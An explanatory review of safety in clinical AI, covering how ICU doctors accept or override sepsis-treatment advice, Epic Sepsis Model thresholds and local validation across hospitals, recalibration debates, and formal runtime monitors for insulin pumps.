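Even a doctor who refuses advice can be influenced by it. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Before seeing any advice, the doctors with eye-tracking data had typically differed from the group average by only 0.04. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for senior help, which reduces the danger somewhat.

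*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured this influence in an earlier experiment, using advice from the real AI Clinician. The researchers recruited 86 intensive care doctors and prepared 24 patient scenarios from MIMIC-III. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For each of the other 12, the doctor saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

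Compared with showing doctors the data alone, showing them the AI's advice shifted prescriptions by 90 mL an hour of fluid and 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute of vasopressor. When the advice came with an explanation, the shifts were 85 and 0.05, so the explanation had no measurable extra influence. The simple explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the average patient in the same state, and some doctors thought the list made little physiological sense. Showing doctors their peers' doses shifted fluid by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so a hospital can't rely on a staff survey to tell whether explanations work.

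These doctors had a table and some graphs but no patient to examine, so beyond their training they had almost nothing that the AI Clinician lacked. The experiment therefore shows what may happen when doctors can't add context, but it doesn't test whether they add it when they can. A doctor in another building who reviews the AI's advice using the same numbers is in much the same position.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

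Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) studied how 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital system reason about such advice by asking them to think aloud. The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on a newer edition of the Boston database and chose four real patients at moments when its advice differed from what doctors usually did. Each clinician treated one patient without the AI and three with it.

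Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Twelve took some parts of it and changed or postponed others. One of them was about to follow advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Three either followed the advice completely or made their own decision, depending on how sure they felt. The remaining two accepted at least part of it every time. Both were senior doctors, but experience didn't seem to explain how participants responded to the advice.

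Negotiation is close to what the common answer requires, because the clinician keeps the advice and corrects the part that doesn't fit. However, Sivaraman and colleagues also found that each participant's trust in the advice stayed fairly constant across types of patient. A clinician who supplies missing context should trust the system with an ordinary septic patient but doubt it with an unusual one. Perhaps participants would have done so if the exception were as obvious as a brain haemorrhage, but none of the four patients had anything like that.

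Eleven participants said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responds to extra fluid. These checks could reveal the kind of fluid overload that the records miss. But participants couldn't perform them in the study, so it shows only what clinicians say they would do. Their practice may differ, as it did among the Edinburgh doctors, who said they would set individual pressure targets but mostly used 65.

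### The cost of checking

If a doctor examines the patient, reads the notes and works out a dose before accepting each recommendation, the system saves no time and loses much of its benefit, though it might still prompt a useful second thought. If the doctor accepts the advice without these checks, nobody supplies the missing fact. Checking only the doubtful recommendations would be a sensible compromise, but the doctor needs some way to recognise them. A system that doesn't know about the spasm can present its advice for that patient as confidently as for any other.

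Checking also takes effort. Participants in the think-aloud study rated cases as harder when they saw the AI's advice with alternative treatments than when they had no AI. One participant expected the advice to depend on central venous pressure, found that the explanation listed a blood test for kidney function instead, and spent time guessing why. Participants who ignored the advice sometimes became less confident in their own decisions, even though they didn't intend to change them.

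Experts can also accept advice too easily, a tendency known as automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. All of them could see the image, so their errors didn't come from missing information.

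Training doctors in AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was error-free.

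A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice. Half of its 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. This is a promising way to make checking easier, but it works best for errors that another reader of the same case could find. If nobody has recorded the spasm, neither the three extra models nor a doctor working from the record will have that information. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* warns that agreement between clinician and model is not independent confirmation when both reason from the same data.

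### Could the unsafe advice be right?

Unlike these experiments with planted errors, sepsis treatment mostly has no correct answer, and Festor and colleagues caution that their labels could be challenged for this reason. A dose that looks far too high or too low for the average patient might be right for a particular one. The researchers designed the unsafe advice so that most clinicians would find it inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive care doctors checked it. The 83% therefore measures how often doctors rejected advice that other doctors would also reject. Agreement among doctors is probably a good enough test of safety when the advice is to increase vasopressor dramatically at an already high blood pressure.

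Relying on clinicians to supply the missing context is less satisfactory when a system is meant to improve on current practice, since some of its best advice will look wrong to them. The researchers call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma": the advice leads to better results on average but is sometimes worse, and doctors get no context to help them tell when. One participant in the think-aloud study rejected a recommendation because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Some evidence favours starting vasopressors early, so the AI may have been right about that patient, though nobody can know whether it was.

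A doctor who refuses the system's advice because the patient has arterial spasm is acting on a fact the system lacks. That is a better reason than finding the advice unfamiliar, since a doctor who refuses for that reason may only be following habit.

### What staff wanted from an autonomous pump

Refusing advice gets harder when a device acts by itself. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project studied this with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports one part of the project, interviews with four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The interviews were about an imagined pump that would measure a diabetic patient's blood sugar continuously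 and adjust the insulin within preset limits.

Staff wanted to be able to override the insulin pump manually, as intensive care nurses often spend a whole shift with one patient and feel responsible for the treatment. They also wanted alerts and feedback to show what the pump was doing. One described a patient who was expected to need one or two mL of insulin an hour but was already on four, with no fall in blood sugar. In such a case, the pump could raise the dose to six, eight or twelve mL, or it could alert someone to a problem. A nurse might then find that the line has come loose, which more insulin won't fix. But too many alerts would be counterproductive, as intensive care staff can already face over 1,000 alarms in a shift.

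Some staff had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived, and worried that nobody could take over if the pump failed. The project's guidance, the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, sets requirements that address these concerns. Clinicians must be able to stay in charge, for example through manual override, and must keep practising their core skills. Designers must define when the system raises an alert, without overloading staff. Hospitals should introduce the system gradually, starting in low-risk areas. That seems prudent, though patients in low-risk areas may not have the unusual conditions that expose a missing constraint.

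The interviews also raise a problem with relying on clinicians to supply the missing context. One nurse told Sujan and colleagues that "sometimes it isn't just numbers", and that you can look at a patient and know the day will go badly. The same nurse adjusts pumps while assessing the patient, so automating the adjustment would save only seconds. If managers respond to automation by giving nurses work elsewhere, the ward loses some of the observation it relies on to correct the machine. Nobody knows how often this happens. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that few studies mentioned the loss of skills and none had tested it systematically over time. The York interviews recorded what people wanted from a pump that didn't exist, so they can't show that an override button would protect patients.

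### Learning from overrides

An override could also help later patients if the hospital records it. A useful record would contain the advice, the data behind it, the doses the clinician gave instead, and a short reason. For the woman with spasm, the reason might be "pressure raised on purpose". One entry proves little, but if doctors refuse to cut the vasopressor in nearly all patients with spasm and seldom in others, the rule is probably missing a constraint. The hospital can then add one, such as the patient-specific limit *U*(*c*). The written reason matters because the system's data may show nothing unusual about these patients.

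Developers would also need to receive these records. One developer told Sujan and colleagues that the company would want to know when a system misbehaved, but that somebody would have to agree on who pays for collecting the data. At the time of the interviews, manufacturers had only sporadic contact with hospitals, often after something had gone wrong.

However, an override doesn't show who was right. Suppose a fraction *p* of a system's recommendations is unsafe, and doctors stop safe and unsafe advice as often as they did in the simulation. The share of stopped recommendations that are unsafe is then

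0.83*p* / (0.83*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*))

In the simulation *p* was one third, which gives 59%. If only one recommendation in 20 is unsafe, the share falls to 13%, so about seven out of eight overrides would reject safe advice. Those doctors need not be wrong, since more than one dose can be acceptable. But a developer who added a constraint for every override would mostly be copying doctors' preferences. Some overrides may not concern the dose at all. In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Professor Lawton describes an autonomous system that he has never left running for more than four hours, because it eventually does something he can't follow and he turns it off.

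A lack of overrides does not prove safety either, because the doctors in the simulation let 17% of the unsafe advice through. Counts of accepted and rejected advice would also misrepresent the clinicians who negotiated. A clinician who gives fluid at noon and starts the recommended vasopressor at two o'clock has first rejected the advice and then accepted most of it, so the record needs doses and times.

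To judge an override, reviewers need evidence beyond the refusal itself. They can check the doctor's reason against the notes, or ask other clinicians to assess both treatments without knowing which one came from the machine. Patient outcomes are harder to use, because if doctors override more often for their sickest patients, overrides will appear to cause deaths. For the woman with spasm, an order in the notes would confirm that her doctors meant to keep her pressure high, but not whether that was good for her.

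## One sepsis alert model, different thresholds in each hospital

A doctor who overrides a recommendation supplies context for one patient, but a hospital can supply it for all its patients by setting a sepsis system's *alert threshold*, the score at or above which the system warns staff. The threshold is a safety constraint because it limits how high a patient's score can rise before staff get a warning. If it is too high, staff get no warning about some patients who are developing sepsis, and if it is too low, they get so many false alarms that they may start to ignore them.

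Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, and researchers have compared its results at several of them. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies electronic records for about 42% of the US acute care market, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

### Two versions of the model

Every 15 minutes, the model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. Unlike the AI Clinician, it doesn't recommend a treatment. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

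Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gave each measurement a fixed weight, which was the same in every hospital, and combined the weighted measurements into a score. The inputs included orders for antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals could choose their own threshold, but *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing a threshold is not enough to fit a model to a hospital's patients and standards of care.

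Outside researchers found that version 1 performed worse than Epic had reported. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUCs at the 11 sites in those studies ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Nine of the sites came from a single study, in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s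 ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. For the sepsis model, this is true of all three studies.

Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic fixes the inputs and the general design, the hospital matches the inputs to its data, and training on past patients' records determines how much each input counts. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for training. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

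### Four health systems, each with its own training

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The data were prospective, meaning the model scored patients in real time after each site switched it on. Version 1 kept running without showing alerts, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. Each site had trained version 2 on its own past patients before using it.

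The researchers compared the sites at the same *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a system flags. For each site, they found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. They then calculated *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged, and *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true cases.

| Health system | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
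|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but the table shows that sites still differed after local training. The training may have narrowed these differences. Wong and colleagues can't tell, because no site ran the model without local training.

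Differences between patients probably explain some of the variation. The Michigan and Oregon data each came from one large referral hospital with many complicated cases. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, because the patient is often already ill in ways that resemble sepsis. Local training can fit the model to Michigan's patients, but it can't make the septic ones easier to tell apart from the rest.

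Clinicians could see the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. However, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. The study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

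### What an alert means at each site

Bayes' rule shows how the share of patients with sepsis affects the value of an alert. If *p* is that share, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

For Michigan, this gives

(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags about 163 of the 959 without sepsis, so roughly one alert in eight involves sepsis.

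For Oregon, the calculation is

(0.60 × 0.064) / (0.60 × 0.064 + 0.12 × 0.936) = 0.0384 / 0.1507 ≈ 0.25

The reported figure is 0.26, and the small difference comes from rounding. An alert is about twice as likely to be correct in Oregon as in Michigan, partly because sepsis is more common there. If Michigan had Oregon's rate of sepsis but kept its own specificity, its positive predictive value would rise from 0.13 to about 0.19. The rest of the gap comes from Oregon's higher specificity.

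The same arithmetic explains why MetroHealth has the highest AUC but only the third-highest positive predictive value. At MetroHealth, the model is best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but fewer than two in 100 patients have sepsis, so even a low rate of false alarms produces several of them for each true case.

### Why one national threshold would not give equal protection

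Suppose a regulator wanted every hospital to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases and required them all to alert at a score of 29, the threshold that achieves this in Oregon. Michigan would catch fewer than 60%, because it has to alert at 14 to reach the target. Emory and MetroHealth would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the target requires. If the regulator chose 14 instead, Michigan would meet the target exactly and the other three would have more unnecessary alerts.

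If *t* is the threshold and *c* the hospital, the regulator's intention is

sensitivity(*t*, *c*) ≥ 0.60

The highest *t* that satisfies this constraint is 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A rule that sets the same *t* for every hospital lets sensitivity vary, even though sensitivity is what the regulator cares about. Local training makes a shared threshold even harder to justify, because scores of 29 in Oregon and Michigan now come from differently trained models.

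A national sensitivity target would be better than a national score threshold, but hospitals that met it still wouldn't be equally safe. At 60% sensitivity, Michigan has about 163 false alarms per 1,000 encounters and MetroHealth about 39. The 60% is also not the overall detection rate, because it leaves out some patients with early sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory, though doctors may have recognised many of these early cases without help.

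Nobody can calculate how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case. Patel and colleagues want each institution to set its threshold by weighing benefits against harms for its own use of the model. A hospital where a nurse screens every alert before a doctor sees it can probably use a lower threshold than one where each alert interrupts a doctor. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in a statement that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts.

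### Which definition of sepsis?

All these figures depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, on 198,494 encounters in 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters, and they ran it without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

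Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, is common in research and requires a suspected infection with organ dysfunction. SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reporting in the US, combines organ dysfunction with older criteria for inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally, has stricter criteria for infection, including sustained antibiotic treatment.

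| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model's AUC is highest under SEP-1. But when the researchers set the threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alerts were true cases under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. SEP-1 cases are rarer than Sepsis-3 cases, so more of the alerts count as false under SEP-1.

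A hospital can therefore make the model look better or worse without changing it. National bodies wrote the definitions, but the hospital chooses which one to test against and may have reasons to prefer one. A manager responsible for the SEP-1 quality figures could reasonably pick a different threshold from a doctor who wants to treat organ failure early. Researchers can also apply the same definition differently. For Sepsis-3, Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with a full scoring system, while researchers at Tufts Medicine in Boston used a shorter version.

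The effect also appears in two studies of version 1 at the University of Michigan. Both used a threshold of 6 and had almost the same AUC, but one found a positive predictive value of 12% and the other 8%. They defined sepsis differently, and the recorded rate was 6.6% in one and 4.9% in the other, which probably explains much of the gap. Patel and colleagues cite the two studies as evidence that a threshold performs differently at different sites, although their own table lists the University of Michigan for both.

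### Performance without local training

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) at Tufts tested the general version of the model, without local training. They ran it silently for 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point until a hospital has tested the model on its own patients. The AUC was 0.86, sensitivity was 62% and positive predictive value was 14.5%.

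This AUC is within the range that the four health systems reached with local training, and higher than the figures for Michigan and Oregon. That weakens any claim that the model works only after training on local records. Tufts has different patients, though, and local training might still have improved its result. A fair test would run both versions on the same patients, and none of these studies did that.

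At Tufts, the single threshold also performed very differently across age groups. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and raised almost no false alarms. Among those over 69, it caught 67% but also flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. The 35% is uncertain because the youngest group had only 54 cases. Still, a hospital that looked only at its overall sensitivity of 62% would not notice the difference between age groups.

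Tuttle and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing such models overstates their accuracy. They got the AUC of 0.86 by taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time and don't know which hours will matter. When the researchers judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alarms for each real one.

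Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later correct alert. A hospital needs to test its threshold and muting rule together, because changing one alters the effect of the other.

### Recalibration and local retraining

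A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a risk of *x*%, about *x*% go on to have the event. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart attack model whose predictions are 20 times too low. Its AUC could still be excellent, because it ranks patients correctly. But a patient with a true risk of 40% would hear that it was 2% and might refuse a treatment that would help.

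Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves most of the model unchanged. In the simplest form, the hospital multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Doubling the odds, for example, turns a risk of 10% into about 18%. This makes the predicted risks more accurate without changing how patients rank by risk.

Recalibrating this way has the same effect on alerts as moving the threshold. If a hospital doubles every patient's predicted odds and alerts at 18%, it flags the same patients as it did at 10% before recalibrating. Recalibration is still useful when a doctor reads the risk as a percentage, but it can't help a hospital whose model ranks the wrong patients highest.

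Local retraining can change the order in which the model ranks patients, because it changes how much each input counts. A blood test that strongly suggests sepsis in a community hospital may mean less in a cancer centre, where many patients have abnormal results for other reasons. After retraining on the cancer centre's records, the model can give that test less weight. Retraining takes far more data than choosing a threshold, and a hospital usually can't do it without the manufacturer, because it requires technical access and may have legal consequences.

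### The case against adjusting by reflex

Swaminathan and colleagues object to *reflexive* recalibration, which is adjusting a model as soon as its predictions are off, without asking why. They imagine a model, developed at Hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model's predictions don't fit its patients and recalibrates it. The mismatch arose because the two hospitals examine tumour samples differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, most other hospitals should keep the original model. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, even Hospital B should keep the original, because the recalibrated model will soon be wrong.

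Similarly, a hospital might find that the sepsis alert model misses many patients in their first hour. The cause may be that the hospital's laboratory is slow to return the blood counts the model needs. Retraining the model wouldn't make the results arrive sooner, but changing how staff order and process the test might.

They also argue that "local" has no natural boundary. It could mean a ward, a hospital, a city or a continent, and patients in London probably differ more from those in northeast England than from those in Paris. Results from Mass General Brigham support this argument, since the model's performance seems to depend more on the department than on the type of hospital. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.88 in academic hospitals, 0.90 in community hospitals and 0.89 in small rural hospitals. For individual predictions over the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in emergency departments,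 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms also varied within the group. It was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital couldn't simply program the alert to use 18 for those patients, because nobody knows when a patient arrives at the emergency department whether they will be admitted.

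Knowing the cause of a difference between hospitals can also make local data unnecessary. Swaminathan and colleagues cite models that predict prostate biopsy results. Research studies record any family history of prostate cancer, while ordinary clinics tend to note only the serious cases, so a recorded family history is a stronger sign of cancer in clinic data. Any hospital can choose the right model by checking how it records family history.

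This argument is convincing against automatic adjustment, but less so as advice for a hospital whose alerts are failing now. Finding a cause takes expertise and good data, which Swaminathan and colleagues admit may not be available. Hellmeier and colleagues instead want hospitals and manufacturers to test and retrain periodically whatever the cause, since some causes will be unforeseen. They have a commercial interest in this, as they all work for or hold shares in x-cardiac, which has applied for a patent covering parts of their method.

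A hospital can change its threshold while it investigates and change it back if the cause turns out to be temporary. Retraining the model is harder to undo and to understand, so it makes sense to wait to retrain until someone has an explanation.

### Testing again at each site

*Local validation* means testing a system on an institution's own data and workflow before relying on it there. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every site should do this before deployment and repeat it afterwards. They argue that success at a few other hospitals proves little, because models depend on how a hospital delivers care as well as on biology. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. *There is no such thing as a validated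 prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also recommends a local study before use, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

Nigam Shah co-wrote both the paper for recurring validation and the paper against reflexive recalibration. The papers are compatible if testing only detects a problem and people then decide how to respond. But Youssef and colleagues, who argue for recurring validation, also propose that hospitals retrain the model on the data from a silent trial, which is close to what the paper against reflexive recalibration warns against.

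The two papers also disagree about cost. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that 5,000 separate studies would take too much time and money. This is a serious problem for retraining, but less so for validation. The two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 11,215 encounters and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need nearly three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for training, but about 11 months to see 100 cases of sepsis, the low end of Van Calster and colleagues' rule of thumb for a validation study. Tufts, by comparison, recorded 1,049 cases in 11 weeks. Small hospitals can also share the work, as the nine hospitals in Boston and its region did when they trained one model together.

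More local data won't correct for missed diagnoses, because the researchers' version of Sepsis-3 counts only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital often overlook sepsis in, say, elderly patients without a fever, the records will show those patients as not having it. A model retrained there would learn to give similar patients low scores, and it would pass local validation, which relies on the same records. To catch this, doctors would have to read a sample of patient notes, including those of patients who never triggered an alert, and decide for themselves who had sepsis.

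Successful alerts can distort the records too. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ failure. The records then show a high score and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on enough of these cases, it may learn to stop warning about the patients it had been helping. Hellmeier and colleagues say this problem needs more research. Data from a silent trial don't have this problem if no older alert system was running at the time, but a hospital can't keep a useful warning switched off to collect clean data.

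## Monitors with rules for one patient or one care pathway

A hospital that sets its own alert threshold still applies that threshold to every patient, even if it works much better for some age groups than for others, as it did at Tufts. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a system's inputs and actions against stated rules while the system operates. It can apply limits that fit a single patient, and it can raise an alarm or replace an action before the action takes effect.

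Researchers have designed one monitor that learns its limits from a diabetic patient's simulated responses to insulin, and another that takes its limits from the care a doctor has prescribed. The first has run only on simulated patients and old records, and the second is still a proposal. Both are useful examples because their rules are exact, so anyone can work out what a rule allows for a given patient.

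### Rules about measurements over time

A nurse can follow the instruction "don't let the patient's blood pressure stay low", but a computer needs an exact threshold and duration. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for writing such rules precisely. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out its standard form. A rule combines comparisons, such as "mean arterial pressure is at least 55", using "not", "and" and terms for time. *Always* means a condition must hold at every moment of a period. *Eventually within a window* means it must hold at least once during the window.

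In STL, an engineer could add the missing time limit to scenario A, the AI Clinician's rule on untreated low blood pressure:

always (*MAP* < 55 → eventually within 60 minutes, *MAP* ≥ 55)

*MAP* is the mean arterial pressure in mmHg, and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". A patient's *MAP* may fall below 55 but must return to at least 55 within an hour.

STL can also give a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a patient meets or breaks a rule. A positive score means that the rule holds, and a negative score means that it doesn't. The score follows from four definitions:

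- For a comparison *x* ≥ *k*, it is *x* − *k*.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two scores.
- For "always A", it is the smallest score of A in the period.
- For "eventually A", it is the largest score of A in the window.

Suppose a patient's pressure readings, taken 15 minutes apart, are 58, 53, 51, 54 and 57 mmHg. Their margins above 55 are 3, −2, −4, −1 and 2. The readings score −4 under a strict rule that the pressure must always be at least 55, because the lowest reading was 4 mmHg too low. They score 2 under the rule with the time limit, because the pressure recovered within the hour and ended 2 mmHg above 55.

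A monitor can report that an "always" rule is broken at the first bad reading, but it can report that an "eventually" rule is broken only after the window closes. Chen and colleagues use an existing method that tracks the highest and lowest scores still possible and narrows the range with each reading. The monitor can decide early once the whole range is above or below zero.

### From a hazard to an insulin rule

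People with type 1 diabetes can use an artificial pancreas, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller. About every five minutes, the controller estimates the patient's blood glucose and *insulin on board* (insulin in the body that has yet to act), then sets the pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death, while too little damages tissue over time and can kill in extreme cases.

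*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that sits between the controller and the pump. It reads the sensor data and the controller's commands but needs no access to the controller's internal workings, so the same rules can work with different controllers.

The method starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers and clinicians list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the hazards are too much and too little insulin. They then choose the measurements that describe the patient's situation: glucose, insulin on board, and whether each is rising or falling. The controller has four commands: increase, decrease, maintain or stop the insulin. A program can list every combination of situation and command, and the analysts (or a simulation) pick out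 the ones that could cause a hazard.

This produced 12 rules. Eleven of them have the form

always (context → do not issue this command)

and the remaining one requires the pump to stop when glucose falls below a certain level. The analysts can write all the rules without knowing the exact thresholds. For example, they may agree that increasing insulin is dangerous when glucose is already low and falling and a lot of insulin is still active, without agreeing on how much "a lot" is.

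With illustrative numbers, that rule could read:

always (glucose < 120 and falling, and insulin on board > 2 units and rising → do not increase insulin)

The 120 is the controller's glucose target in mg/dL, and the 2 units are the threshold learned for this patient. Suppose her glucose is 105 and falling, she has 2.4 units of insulin on board and rising, and a faulty controller orders more. Her glucose is still normal, but the monitor blocks the command because more insulin is likely to push it too low. The monitor would allow the same command for a patient whose learned threshold is 3 units. In the notation *g*(*s*, *a*, *c*) ≤ *d*, the patient's threshold is part of the context *c*, so two patients with the same readings can have different limits.

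To learn the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the controller fail in simulation. A program set its variables to zero, froze them, pushed them to their maximum or minimum, or added an error. The researchers collected the runs that ended in a hazard and searched for thresholds close to the values in those runs, with the runs still on the unsafe side. If *r* is the distance by which a hazardous run falls on the unsafe side, the search minimises the average of

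*e*^(−*r*) + *r* − 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*r*))

This penalty is deliberately lopsided. It is about 17 for a threshold that leaves a hazardous run 3 units on the safe side, and about 2 for one that leaves it 3 units on the unsafe side. Squared error would penalize both equally, and could produce a threshold that lets some dangerous commands through.

The thresholds differ between patients, but the definition of a hazard is the same for all of them. Zhou and colleagues labelled a run hazardous when a standard index of glucose risk passed a fixed cut-off and kept rising. The monitor therefore learns how much insulin leads a particular patient into danger, but not whether that patient's doctor would define danger differently.

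### Results on simulated patients

The researchers ran OpenAPS, an open-source controller, with Glucosym, a simulator that models 10 real adults with type 1 diabetes. They ran a second controller, Basal-Bolus, with 10 virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing before clinical trials. Each run covered about 12 hours in which the patient had eaten dinner and gone to sleep. The researchers tested 882 faults on each of the 20 patient profiles, for a total of 17,640 runs.

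The share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across the 10 Glucosym patients, even though the set of faults was the same for each. This variation is a good reason to want personal thresholds. To test whether they help, the researchers learned one set of thresholds from 70% of the patients and compared it with personal thresholds for the remaining three.

| Patient | Hazards missed, shared thresholds | Hazards missed, own thresholds | F1 score, shared | F1 score, own |
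|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| H | 21% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| J | 28% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.97 |

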